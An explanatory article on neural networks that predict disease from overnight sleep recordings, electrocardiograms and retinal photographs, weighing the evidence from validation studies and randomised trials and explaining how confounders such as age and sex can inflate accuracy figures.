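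### Learning from nights without diagnoses

The network cuts each signal into five-second pieces and turns every piece into a list of 128 numbers. It then summarises five minutes of each type of signal (brain and eyes, heart, muscles, breathing) in another such list. Training consists of a matching task. The network takes, say, the heart summary for one five-minute stretch and compares it with 32 candidates. One candidate is the average of the brain, muscle and breathing summaries from the same stretch, and the other 31 come from elsewhere in the data. The network gives the true partner a probability:

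p = exp(s₁/τ) / [exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + … + exp(s₃₂/τ)]

Here s₁ is the similarity between the heart summary and its true partner, s₂ to s₃₂ are its similarities to the wrong candidates, and τ sets how strongly differences between these similarities affect p. The error is −log p. A network that guesses at random gives each candidate a probability of 1/32, for an error of about 3.5, while one that gives the true partner a probability of 90% has an error of about 0.1.

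To match the signals well, the network has to find what they have in common, such as a change in heart rate that accompanies a pause in breathing. It could also use features unrelated to physiology, such as the same faint hum that one laboratory's amplifier might leave on every channel.

Because matching requires no diagnoses, the researchers could include nearly 19,000 recordings without diagnoses from a company, BioSerenity. They then froze the network and trained a smaller one on its output. For a nine-hour night, the first network produces about 3.3 million numbers, which the smaller one reduces to 128. The smaller network combines these with the patient's age and sex to calculate a risk score for each disease. Whenever a patient in the training data receives a diagnosis, the training method adjusts the weights to push that patient's score for the disease above the scores of patients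 who were still free of it at that point.

### The C-index and the 130 diseases

The concordance index, or C-index, measures how well a model predicts who will fall ill first. It uses only pairs of patients whose order is known:

C = correctly ranked pairs / pairs whose order is known

Suppose Ann is diagnosed after one year and Ben after three. Carla is still healthy when she leaves the study after two years, and Dev stays healthy for all six years. Ann falls ill before each of the others, and Ben before Dev. The pair of Ben and Carla doesn't count, because she leaves before his diagnosis and nobody knows which of them falls ill first. If the model ranks their risk from highest to lowest as Ben, Ann, Dev, Carla, it orders three of the four usable pairs correctly, so its C-index is 0.75. The C-index has the same scale as the AUC.

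The researchers tested SleepFM on 5,019 Stanford patients kept out of training. Of the 1,041 diseases common enough to study, 130 reached at least 0.75 on both the C-index and the six-year AUC, which compares people who fell ill within six years with people who did not. The six-year AUC was 0.93 for Parkinson's disease and 0.90 for both prostate and breast cancer. *New AI model predicts disease risk while you sleep*, a Stanford press release (Bai, 2026), reports C-indices of 0.89 for Parkinson's disease and prostate cancer and 0.87 for breast cancer.

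With so many diseases tested, some would look predictable by luck, so the researchers also required a P value below 0.01 after correcting for the number of tests. That makes luck an unlikely explanation for the 130. But a model given only the patient's age could meet the same standard for some diseases of old age.

### How much of the prediction comes from sleep

The cancer results are the most surprising, and probably the weakest evidence about sleep. Women do not get prostate cancer, and SleepFM receives each patient's sex. Suppose the researchers ranked men and women together, and half of the patients without prostate cancer were women. A model that used sex alone would rank every man with the cancer above all the women and would be guessing among the men:

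AUC = share of women + share of men × AUC among men = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

To reach 0.90, a model would need an AUC of 0.80 among the men. Age could account for much of that, since the clinic's patients were between 2 and 96 years old and prostate cancer is very rare in young people. The same reasoning applies to breast cancer, which is rare in men. The press release also lists pregnancy complications among the strongest predictions, which is unsurprising for a model that receives age and sex.

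Thapa and colleagues measured this problem by training a network on demographics only: age, sex, body mass index (BMI) and race or ethnicity. The comparison is a fairly demanding one, because SleepFM itself received only age and sex. They also trained a network with SleepFM's design directly on the diagnoses, without the matching stage. These are the average six-year AUCs for some of the disease groups:

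| Disease group | Demographics only | Sleep, age and sex, without matching stage | SleepFM without age and sex | SleepFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurological | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Blood | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Digestive | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Mental | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Respiratory | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Circulatory | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Cancers and other growths | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

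SleepFM outperforms demographics alone by 0.10 for neurological diseases but by only 0.03 for cancers. Without age and sex as inputs, it does no better on cancers than demographics alone. Even that version has some demographic information, because a sleep recording contains information about both age and sex. When the researchers fitted the same network to estimate them, its age estimates were off by about seven years on average, and it distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.86.

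Without the matching stage, the network predicted disease barely better than demographics alone, even though it used the whole night's recording. From that result, the researchers might have concluded that sleep contains almost no information about future disease.

Some of the gains for single diseases are less impressive than they look. For disorders of the junction between nerve and muscle, SleepFM's C-index was 0.81 and the demographics model's was 0.42. Guessing would score 0.5, so part of the gap comes from the demographics model's unusually poor performance. The result for death from any cause, 0.84 against 0.79, is probably more typical of what sleep data adds.

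A later comparison by the same group found a smaller advantage. For their September 2026 paper on a successor, SleepFM-2, Thapa and colleagues retrained the original design and tested it on 939 diseases:

| Average C-index | Stanford | Second health system |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and BMI | 0.683 | 0.665 |
| Original SleepFM, retrained | 0.709 | 0.676 |
| SleepFM-2 | 0.721 | 0.706 |

This comparison covers different diseases and uses a different measure, so it does not contradict the January figures. But the average gain was small, at 0.011, in the second health system, whose recordings were not used in the matching stage, and SleepFM-2 did considerably better there.

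The September paper also contains a better count than the 130. SleepFM-2 reached a C-index of 0.75 in both health systems for 188 diseases. For 133 of them, adding a score based on sleep alone improved a statistical model that already contained age, sex and BMI. Parkinson's disease was one of the 133, so its high C-index is not just an effect of age.

### Patients who may already have been ill

Thapa and colleagues counted a disease as a future one if its first diagnosis appeared in the records more than seven days after the sleep recording. This excludes trivial cases, but a week is short. Suppose a neurologist suspects Parkinson's disease, sends the patient to the sleep clinic and confirms the diagnosis three weeks later. The study would count this as a future disease, and the six-year AUC would combine it with diagnoses made five years after the recording. Excluding diagnoses from the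 first two years would show how much of the accuracy depends on such patients. SleepFM-2 kept the seven-day rule, and its researchers acknowledge that the model may be detecting unrecognised disease or the effects of treatment.

Most of the patients were also in the clinic for a reason, usually a suspected sleep disorder. This could matter a great deal for Parkinson's disease, because people who act out their dreams, which can be an early sign of the disease, are more likely than most to be tested in a sleep laboratory. The model would have far fewer of these easy cases to find among people without sleep complaints.

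The demographics-only model also lacked the patient's medical history, which doctors normally have. For diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, SleepFM's C-index was 0.81, compared with 0.75 for the demographics-only model. Diabetes affects sleep, so SleepFM may just be identifying patients who have diabetes, which their doctors already know. It may likewise predict mental disorders by detecting medication that patients already take, since a different network can recognise antidepressant use from breathing during sleep.

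### Later patients and another cohort

The researchers trained SleepFM only on data from before 2020, then tested it on 5,132 Stanford recordings made from 2020 onwards. It scored 0.83 for death, 0.80 for heart failure and 0.83 for dementia, close to its results for earlier patients, although the researchers acknowledge some decline. The model therefore probably doesn't depend on equipment or practices that the clinic has since abandoned. But these patients came to the same clinic, and the researchers could follow them for only a few years.

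The researchers also tested SleepFM on data from the Sleep Heart Health Study, which recruited its participants from the community and had not been used in the matching stage. They refitted the second stage on 3,291 participants and tested it on another 2,000. The six-year AUC was 0.82 for stroke, 0.85 for heart failure and 0.88 for death from cardiovascular disease. SleepFM beat the demographics model on five of the six outcomes they compared.

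The test shows that the output of the matching stage is useful outside Stanford. All six outcomes were cardiovascular, so it provides no support for the results on Parkinson's disease or cancer. It also does not externally validate a finished model, because the refitted second stage could learn anything associated with disease in the new cohort, including shortcuts specific to that cohort. Thapa and colleagues also fitted a new second stage for SleepFM-2 in the second health system, and they state that they did not apply the Stanford version there unchanged.

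### What the signals and sleep stages reveal

When asked to interpret the model's predictions, James Zou, a Stanford data scientist who co-led the work, told Bai, "It doesn't explain that to us in English." His team has tried to narrow down what the model relies on by giving it one type of signal or one sleep stage at a time.

Brain signals were best for predicting neurological and mental disorders, the electrocardiogram for circulatory diseases, and breathing for respiratory and metabolic ones. Most sleep stages were about equally useful, with a slight advantage for light sleep and REM sleep in some heart and brain diseases. The match between sensors and diseases is reassuring, since a model that predicted heart disease mainly from a leg sensor would be suspicious. But the comparison shows which sensor was useful, not which pattern in its signal, a limitation it shares with heat maps.

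The ranking of signals may not hold from one hospital to the next. When Thapa and colleagues tested SleepFM-2 on one signal at a time, the electrocardiogram gave the largest average gain at Stanford, but chest movement gave the largest in the second health system. The two rankings were only weakly correlated (0.25). This could be because the patients or equipment differed, or because the model relies on somewhat different cues in the two places.

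Combining all the signals worked best in both papers. Emmanuel Mignot, the sleep doctor who co-led the research, thinks the model gains most from contrasts between signals, such as a brain that looks asleep while the heart looks awake. The September paper has some evidence for this. Averaging the risk scores from separate signals recovered only 63% of the combined model's gain over demographics at Stanford and 38% in the second system, so the model does seem to use relationships between signals, though it is still unclear which ones.

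The same paper found that a single number per patient accounted for about 56% of the variation in SleepFM-2's scores after the effects of age, sex and BMI were removed. That number was almost identical to the patient's average risk across all 939 diseases. Much of the model's output is therefore a general estimate of ill health rather than evidence of 130 separate signs of disease in sleep. Patients with a high general risk tended to have sleep stages that were hard to tell apart and weaker coordination between the front and back of the brain.

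The researchers also calculated 480 measurements that sleep scientists already use, including heart-rate variability and the frequency of breathing pauses. Combined with age, sex and BMI, these gave an average C-index of 0.710 at Stanford, against 0.721 for SleepFM-2. In the second system the gap was wider, 0.677 against 0.706. The established measurements therefore predicted almost as well as SleepFM-2 at Stanford, but they aren't quite an interpretable alternative, because the researchers combined them with another neural network.

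### A second sleep model

In August 2026, Bilal, Araujo and colleagues at IBM and the Cleveland Clinic published *A foundation model for sleep-based risk stratification and clinical outcomes*, which describes a model trained differently. They used about 10,000 recordings in which technicians had marked the sleep stages, breathing pauses and drops in blood oxygen, and trained a network to reproduce these labels. An algorithm then sorted the patients into five groups by how similar their nights were. The sorting did not use later illness or death, so the algorithm could not have tailored the groups to those outcomes. After the sorting, the team compared the patients' later health and ordered the groups by risk.

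They report hazard ratios, which divide the rate of death in one group by the rate in a reference group. For the highest-risk group compared with the lowest, the ratio depended on what they adjusted for:

| Adjusted for | Hazard ratio for death |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.83 |
| Age, gender and BMI | 2.73 |
| The same, plus six existing illnesses | 2.16 |
| The same, plus number of breathing pauses per hour | 2.38 |

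Age, gender and BMI account for much of the raw difference, but patients in the highest-risk group still died at about twice the rate of those in the lowest after the researchers adjusted for existing illnesses, which was not possible in the demographics-only comparison for SleepFM. The usual measure of sleep apnoea, the number of breathing pauses and shallow breaths per hour, had no significant association with death in these patients.

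Bilal and colleagues then applied their model to the Sleep Heart Health Study without refitting it, a stricter test than SleepFM faced there. The highest-risk group again had a higher death rate, but the hazard ratio was only 1.58, with a confidence interval from 1.07 to 2.32. At the Cleveland Clinic it was 2.71 after a similar adjustment. (The paper's methods describe using all five groups in this test, while its discussion refers to a simpler division into two, so it is not entirely clear which version the test supports.)

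The researchers could predict which of the two groups a patient belonged to with over 90% accuracy from a measure of how much of the patient's switching between sleep stages happens at intervals shorter than ten minutes. A doctor can understand this measure. Standard sleep measurements could not reproduce the division into five groups, so what separates them remains unexplained.

The two projects also link high risk to different sleep patterns. Bilal and colleagues associate it with disrupted sleep, whereas patients with a high general risk in SleepFM-2 changed sleep stages less often per hour than others. Both findings may be right, since the measures and adjustments differ, but a doctor could not yet tell a patient which feature of her sleep was worrying.

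*On Sleep-Wake Disorder Identification from Polysomnographic Representations* (Dei Rossi, Fiorillo and colleagues, 2026) compared networks trained on technicians' sleep stages with networks trained without labels, using 7,906 recordings from a registry that neither had used. The networks trained on sleep stages did better when the amount and variety of training data were similar. The task was to identify existing sleep disorders, so the result may not carry over to predicting diseases that appear years later.

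Bilal and colleagues did not have systematic records of medication, so drugs could explain some of the difference between their groups. They and the SleepFM-2 team call for prospective studies before doctors use the scores. In those studies, researchers will also have to work out what a doctor should do for a patient with a high score, since a general warning of ill health does not show which treatment the patient needs.

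## Heart disease found in electrocardiograms that look normal

Electrocardiogram (ECG) researchers have run the prospective studies that the sleep models lack, and some have also run randomised trials, including one in which they counted deaths.

An ECG records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the chest and limbs, usually for ten seconds. A standard machine turns the signals into 12 traces, or leads, which show the same heartbeats from different angles. Each beat starts with an electrical impulse from a cluster of cells in the right atrium, one of the heart's two upper chambers. As the impulse spreads through the atria, it produces a small bump, the P wave. It then passes into the ventricles, the larger lower chambers that pump blood out of the heart, and produces a tall spike, the QRS complex. A broader bump, the T wave, appears as the ventricles recover.

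### What cardiologists read in the trace

Over about a century, cardiologists have learned which changes in an electrocardiogram's waves accompany which diseases, and often why. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples. A thickened left ventricle carries larger currents, which make the spikes taller. Too much potassium in the blood makes the T waves pointed. A blocked artery in the heart can raise the line between the spike and the T wave. Doctors know the mechanism behind each of these changes.

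These signs miss many patients. The usual criteria for a thickened left ventricle have a specificity above 95%, but a sensitivity of only 7–22%. When researchers gave the same recordings to experienced physicians and to neural networks, the networks generally did better:

| Condition | Physicians: sensitivity / specificity | Network: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation or flutter | 71% / 94% | 86% / 94% |
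| Thickened left ventricle | 29% / 95% | 50% / 94% |
| High potassium | 24% / 98% | 68% / 98% |
| Collapsed lung | 35% / 68% | 95% / 88% |

Lin and colleagues warn that these contests included an unusually high share of sick patients and may not reflect ordinary practice. Several of them ran trials that their review covers. Even so, the physicians were close to guessing about collapsed lungs, since they flagged 35% of the patients who had one and 32% of those who did not. The network must have used something in the trace that the physicians could not.

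### Atrial fibrillation behind a normal rhythm

In atrial fibrillation (AF), the atria quiver instead of contracting. Blood can then clot inside them, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Doctors can lower this risk with anticoagulants, drugs that make clotting less likely, but only if they know about the AF. An ECG recorded during an episode shows AF clearly, because the P waves disappear and the spikes come at irregular intervals. But many patients have AF only now and then, and their rhythm is normal between episodes. Mrak, Naji and Dinevski (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Electrocardiograms Recorded in Sinus Rhythm* that conventional screening often misses these patients until complications appear.

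In a 2019 Lancet paper, Attia and colleagues described a neural network that looks for AF between episodes. They trained it on ECGs in normal rhythm to recognise patients who had AF at some other time. *How AI drives innovation in cardiovascular medicine* reports that the study used records from more than 180,000 patients. From a single ECG, the network reached an AUC of 0.87, with a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 79.5%. In the data used for this result, 8.4% of patients had verified AF, so about 26% of the positive results were correct. Some of the others may also have been correct, since a patient can have AF that no ECG recorded.

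"At some other time" can mean before or after the ECG. Suzuki, Motogi and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying patients with atrial fibrillation during sinus rhythm on ECG*, found that their model did especially well when the data included normal ECGs taken after a recorded episode. After diagnosis, patients may take drugs that alter the ECG, and repeated episodes also change the atria. Either effect could help a model recognise known AF but not undiagnosed AF. Parkinson's drugs pose the same problem for the breathing model.

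In a prospective study published in the Lancet in 2022, Noseworthy and colleagues avoided this problem by looking for new cases. They recruited 1,003 people at risk of stroke, used the network to sort them into high-risk and low-risk groups, and gave them monitors that recorded their heart rhythm continuously for up to 30 days. The monitors detected AF in 48 of the 633 high-risk patients (7.6%) and in 6 of the 370 low-risk patients (1.6%). At these rates, a doctor would have to monitor about 13 high-risk patients or about 62 low-risk patients to find one case.

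This is good evidence that the score contains information about undiagnosed AF, although 92% of the high-risk patients had none during monitoring. The sensitivity was 89% and the specificity only 38%, but neither figure applies to ordinary patients. The network put 63% of the participants in the high-risk group, while the 2019 figures imply it would have flagged about 25% of the patients in that study.

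The researchers also compared the participants with 1,003 similar patients who received usual care. Over a median of 9.9 months, doctors diagnosed AF in 10.6% of the high-risk participants and 3.6% of their counterparts under usual care. Much of this difference probably comes from the monitors rather than the model. Among low-risk patients, the rate was also almost three times as high in participants as under usual care (2.4% versus 0.9%), although there were so few cases that this difference could be due to chance. Noseworthy and colleagues did not randomly assign patients to the groups, so other differences between them may also have contributed.

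The network's AUC of 0.87 may also be hard to match at other sites. Lin and colleagues cite a prospective study by Masumura and colleagues of 3,362 adults with normal ECGs and no history of AF, at a site that had not supplied the model's training data. In that study, the AUC was 0.75 and the positive predictive value was 7.3%.

Finding AF helps patients only if doctors then treat it. The same review includes a randomised trial by Liu and colleagues in 520 hospital patients whom a model had flagged for AF and whose doctors were not cardiologists. When the doctors saw the model's result, 23.3% of patients received a new anticoagulant prescription within 90 days, compared with 12.0% when they did not. AF was newly diagnosed in 47.8% and 36.0% of patients, respectively. These diagnosis rates are much higher than in Noseworthy's study, so many of the patients may have had AF that a cardiologist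 could have seen on the ECG. If so, the trial shows the benefit of reading ECGs faster more than that of detecting a hidden cue. Its main outcomes were prescriptions, diagnoses and referrals rather than strokes.

Screening can also fail after an accurate prediction. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a trial by Hill and colleagues, who used a machine learning method to select people in England for AF testing. Among high-risk participants, doctors diagnosed AF or a related disorder in 5.63% of those offered testing and 4.93% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rate was 9.41% among those who took the tests, but people who turn up for a test may differ from those who don't, so 5.63% is the fairer estimate of what the programme achieved.

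### A weak heart pump

The ejection fraction (EF) is the share of the blood in the left ventricle that leaves with each beat:

EF = (volume when full − volume after contraction) / volume when full

A ventricle that holds 120 millilitres when full and 50 after contracting has an EF of 58%. If 80 millilitres remain, the EF is 33%. Many of the trials count 50% or less as low. People can have a low EF for a long time without symptoms, and early treatment may prevent heart failure. Doctors measure EF with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, which is too expensive to offer everyone.

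Cardiologists knew that some causes of a low EF alter the ECG. Years of high blood pressure can make the spikes taller, for example, and an old heart attack can leave an abnormal dip before them. But these signs are not enough to diagnose a low EF. Attia and colleagues reported in another 2019 paper, in Nature Medicine, that a network trained on tens of thousands of ECGs could detect a low EF in people without symptoms. Lin and colleagues report that teams in several countries have since built similar models with AUCs above 0.9.

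People whom the network flagged despite a normal EF were several times more likely than others to develop a weak ventricle over the next five years. The network may have detected damage before it showed on an echocardiogram, or it may have detected a risk factor that doctors would already know about, such as age or high blood pressure.

As with the breathing model, the share of correct alarms depends heavily on who takes the test. In a prospective study of 6,008 patients who had an echocardiogram within a year of their ECG, the AUC was 0.918 and 32% of alarms were correct. In another study, of outpatients with no history of heart failure, the AUC was higher (0.984 at the hospital that developed the model and 0.945 elsewhere), but only 6.9% and 4.9% of alarms were correct because few of these patients had a low EF.

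Yao and colleagues then tested the model in the EAGLE trial, which Nature Medicine published in 2021. They randomly assigned 120 care teams, with 22,641 adult patients who had no known heart failure, to receive the model's results or to continue as usual. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* explains that the model analysed the ECGs of patients in both groups. The researchers could therefore compare flagged patients whose doctors knew about the flag with flagged patients whose doctors did not.

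After a positive result, the doctor received an email suggesting they consider an echocardiogram. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* reports that doctors who neither ordered the test nor gave a reason for not ordering it received more emails. The trial therefore tested the model together with repeated reminders.

Within 90 days, 2.1% of patients in the intervention group had a new diagnosis of low EF, compared with 1.6% in the control group. Among flagged patients, the figures were 19.5% and 14.5%, so ordinary care found about three-quarters as many cases as care with the model. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* reports that the two groups had similar numbers of echocardiograms overall, but more of them went to flagged patients because of the model's results.

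Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, repeated the experiment with hospital inpatients in Taiwan whose doctors were not cardiologists. They used a different model and sent an on-screen alert. New diagnoses within 30 days rose from 1.1% to 1.5%, and from 8.9% to 13.0% among flagged patients. A third trial, by Adedinsewo and colleagues, tested pregnant women and new mothers at six hospitals in Nigeria:

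| Trial | Patients | Low EF found, usual care | Low EF found, with model | Patients per extra diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE, United States | 22,641 | 1.6% | 2.1% | 200 |
| Tsai and colleagues, Taiwan | 13,631 | 1.1% | 1.5% | 250 |
| Adedinsewo and colleagues, Nigeria | 1,195 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 48 |

Although the Nigerian result looks the best, it is the weakest evidence of how well the model works. Every woman in the intervention group had an echocardiogram at the start, as the trial required, so doctors would probably have found more cases in that group even if the model had been useless. The intervention also included a digital stethoscope.

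In the Taiwanese trial, doctors ordered echocardiograms for 231 of the 629 flagged patients in the intervention group and found 79 with a low EF. In the control group, they ordered them for 248 of the 583 flagged patients and found only 50. All of these patients were flagged, so the flag alone can't explain why scans in the intervention group found low EF more often. Cardiologists saw more of the flagged patients in the intervention group (29.3% versus 23.5%) and may have chosen better whom to scan. But Tsai and colleagues examined these consultations only after looking at the data, so this explanation needs a separate test.

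Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, combined the three trials. They estimate that the models raise the number of new diagnoses by 36% (confidence interval 12% to 64%), or one extra diagnosis for every 204 patients. They rate the certainty of this evidence as high in their text but low in their table. The low rating seems more accurate, since the doctors knew which patients had alerts and the trials differed in their interventions and follow-up. When Ahmed and colleagues updated their search in September 2026, results from two more trials were still pending.

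Neither the Taiwanese trial nor EAGLE was designed to show that earlier diagnosis leads to longer or better lives. In the Taiwanese trial, 4.3% of patients in the intervention group and 4.5% in the control group died within 30 days, with a hazard ratio of 1.00. This is only weak evidence against the model, because treatment for a weak heart has little time to work in a month. The economic analysis of EAGLE put the cost at about $28,000 per year of life in good health, but that estimate relies on a mathematical model to project the patients' later health.

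### An alert for the risk of death

Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, measured deaths in a trial of 15,965 patients of 39 physicians at two hospitals in Taiwan. Topol, in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, writes that none of the 88 randomised trials of medical AI he had just reviewed had reducing deaths as its main goal.

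The researchers trained a network to estimate a patient's risk of death from an ECG. They randomly assigned individual patients to care with alerts (8,001) or usual care (7,964), and the network analysed the ECGs of both groups. If a patient in the alert group scored higher than 95% of a reference population, the physician immediately received a smartphone message. Iapoce (2024) reports in *AI-Enabled Electrocardiogram Alert Intervention Reduces All-Cause Mortality* that the message stated that the ECG indicated a high risk of death and added, "Please intensively attend to the patient's conditions." Physicians could open the ECG and the prediction, but the message did not suggest what was wrong or which treatment to give.

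Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% under usual care. The hazard ratio was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.99. The absolute difference and the number of patients per death averted are:

- difference in deaths: 4.3% − 3.6% = 0.7 percentage points
- patients per death averted: 1 / 0.007 ≈ 143

A hospital would therefore need to run the system on about 143 patients to prevent one death within 90 days. The true number could be very different, since applying the two ends of the confidence interval to the 4.3% death rate gives a range of about 78 to 2,300 patients.

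Almost all of the benefit was among flagged patients. *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives* gives the share of patients whom the network flagged and the share of those who died. Combined with the overall death rates, these figures allow a rough reconstruction:

| | Alert group | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 712 | 685 |
| Deaths among them | 114 (16%) | 158 (23%) |
| Other patients | 7,289 | 7,279 |
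| Deaths among them | 174 (2.4%) | 185 (2.5%) |

Among flagged patients, the difference was 7 percentage points, or about one death averted for every 14 patients. This result deserves more trust than most subgroup results, which often mislead because researchers who divide patients in enough ways will find a benefit somewhere by chance. The researchers planned this analysis in advance, and physicians received messages only about flagged patients, so a real benefit would be expected mainly in that group. A statistical test also suggested that the effect really differed between flagged and other patients (P = 0.026).

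Flagged patients in the alert group received more intensive care than those under usual care. Topol writes that the alert typically led to transfer to the intensive care unit and made physicians more aware of the risk. *Economic analysis of an AI-enabled ECG alert system* found higher spending on intensive care and medication in the alert group. The estimated cost was $59,500 per death averted, with a confidence interval from a small saving to almost $386,000.

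It is less clear which of these actions kept patients alive. The largest relative effect was on deaths from heart disease, which occurred in 0.2% of flagged patients in the alert group (about one death) and 2.4% under usual care (about 16). It is hard to believe that a message naming no disease cut these deaths by more than 90%, and with so few deaths, chance has probably exaggerated the effect. Even if the whole reduction was real, 15 fewer deaths from heart disease would account for only about a third of the difference in deaths among flagged patients. The rest of the difference was in deaths from other causes, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not fully worked out how the alert reduced mortality.

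Topol compares the benefit among flagged patients to that of the most effective medical treatments, such as statins for people with heart disease. This seems premature for a single trial whose confidence interval ends at 0.99, since a few more deaths in the alert group could have made the result statistically insignificant. The trial also included only two hospitals and a small number of physicians. Many of its authors may profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system use the algorithm, whose weights are not public.

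The trial randomised patients rather than physicians, so the same physician could be treating patients in both groups. If an alert gave one patient the last bed in intensive care, an equally sick patient under usual care might have gone without it. The trial would then have counted a death averted in the alert group and perhaps an additional death in the usual-care group, although the hospital as a whole had saved nobody. The trial could also have underestimated the benefit, if physicians learned from the alerts to recognise dangerous cases and treated everyone better. Randomising whole hospitals, or at least whole care teams as in EAGLE, would reduce both problems.

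No second trial appears to have confirmed the result. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, found no other randomised trial with a reduction in deaths as its primary outcome. Tests of similar models on old records suggest that a new trial would need to first check the model on local patients. Lin and colleagues report that one model, which predicts death within five years, had an AUC of 0.831 at the hospital where it was developed but 0.654 in the UK Biobank, a large study of British volunteers. Its specificity fell from 75.8% to 32.8%, so it would have wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the volunteers who survived. A new cut-off could restore the specificity but would not improve the AUC.

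### Looking for the cue in the heartbeat

For AF there is at least a plausible mechanism. *Artificial Intelligence–driven Detection, Mapping, and Personalized Therapy for Atrial Fibrillation* describes the idea that disease of the atrial muscle precedes or accompanies AF and leaves faint traces in the ECG even when the rhythm is normal. For instance, scar tissue in the atria could slow the impulse and slightly change the P wave. *Artificial Intelligence and ECG* names changes in the P wave and tiny fluctuations in rhythm as possible cues. Both suggestions fit what cardiologists know about AF, but that doesn't show that the network uses these cues.

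The network could also gain accuracy just by recognising older hearts, since AF becomes more common with age. Lin and colleagues note that other networks can estimate a person's age and sex from an ECG, although experts cannot explain how. Doctors already estimate the risk of AF from age and other clinical facts, using scores such as CHARGE-AF. Tarabanis, Koesmahargyo and colleagues write in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Sinus Electrocardiograms for the Detection of Paroxysmal Atrial Fibrillation* that it remains unclear how much the networks add to such scores. *Artificial Intelligence and ECG* reports that combining the networks with the scores gives the most accurate predictions, which suggests that the ECG contains some information that the clinical facts do not.

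One way to look for the cue is to redraw the heartbeat as the risk score changes. Researchers train one network to compress a heartbeat into a short list of numbers, z, and another, the decoder D, to draw the heartbeat again from that list. They then find the direction d in which the numbers tend to change as the risk score rises, and move a typical heartbeat along it:

redrawn heartbeat = D(z + αd)

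Here α sets how far they move it. If the P wave widens as α increases, a cardiologist can see the change and consider what might cause it. This is more informative than a heat map, which could only mark the P wave as important.

But a redrawn heartbeat may show only what usually accompanies a high score. If older patients have both higher scores and wider P waves, the redrawn P wave will widen as the score rises, even if the model ignores it. Researchers can check by giving the altered heartbeat back to the original model and seeing whether the score rises. The method also misses anything that isn't in a single beat, such as the small fluctuations in rhythm that might be a cue for AF, and it does not establish a mechanism by itself. Sau, Pastika and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for mortality and cardiovascular risk estimation*, criticise earlier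 models because they are not explainable and because doctors cannot act on their predictions for an individual patient.

To find out what the mortality alert relies on, its developers compared its score with information doctors already had. The score correlated most strongly with age, heart rate and the Modified Early Warning Score, which nurses calculate from signs such as pulse, blood pressure and breathing. Age mattered mainly among patients at relatively low risk, and the other two among those at higher risk. Under usual care, flagged patients were more likely to die of cancer and sepsis as well as heart attacks, even after adjustment for age and sex. The score therefore seems to measure largely how ill a patient is in general, as does much of SleepFM-2's output.

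So the hospitals may not have needed a neural network. The trial compared alerts with no alerts, so some of the benefit could have come from prompting physicians to look again at very sick patients, however those patients were identified. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning care teams to receive alerts either from the network or from a short formula based on age, heart rate and the early warning score. If the formula saved as many lives, hospitals could use it instead, and physicians would know the reason for each alert.

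## A patient's sex read from photographs of the retina

Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, much as other networks can tell a patient's race from X-rays. Researchers have tried to teach people to read sex from these photographs too. People can more plausibly claim to understand a cue if they can learn to use it themselves than if they have only seen a hint of it, such as a redrawn heartbeat that can suggest what an ECG network relies on.

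A retinal photograph, also called a fundus photograph, shows the optic disc as a pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Arteries and veins spread from the disc in wide arcs above and below the macula, the area of sharpest vision. The fovea is a small pit at the centre of the macula. The choroid, a layer behind the retina, contains larger blood vessels that sometimes show through.

Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) say in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* that their model has no clinical use, and nobody needs a retinal photograph to find out a patient's sex. But sex is a good test case because records give it for practically every patient, whereas some apparent false alarms for atrial fibrillation may be real cases that no ECG has recorded. Patients of the same sex also don't mostly take the same drugs, as patients with Parkinson's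 disease do. Ophthalmologists have examined retinas since the mid-1800s without learning to tell men's from women's. If they can tell them apart after researchers have studied a model, they have probably learned something from it.

### Why accuracy varies between studies

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors in Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2018), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained neural networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients to estimate sex, age, blood pressure, smoking and other risk factors for heart disease. The AUC for sex was 0.97 in both groups of test patients, while the AUC for smoking was only 0.71.

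Korot and colleagues, who are clinicians, built their model without writing any code, using a Google service that designs and trains a network automatically. They trained it on 173,819 photographs from the UK Biobank. On later photographs from the same project, the AUC was 0.93 and the accuracy 86.5%. (For one of these photographs, the patient's recorded sex and genetic sex differed. The model's "wrong" answer matched the genetic sex.)

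On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, the accuracy fell to 78.6%. The model was right for 85.4% of the photographs without foveal disease, but for only 69.4% of those with it. Almost all of the decline came from diseased eyes, so the new hospital and different camera had very little effect on accuracy. Korot and colleagues infer that the fovea is important to the model. That may be right, but UK Biobank volunteers are mostly healthy, so the model may have failed because the diseased eyes were unlike those in its training data.

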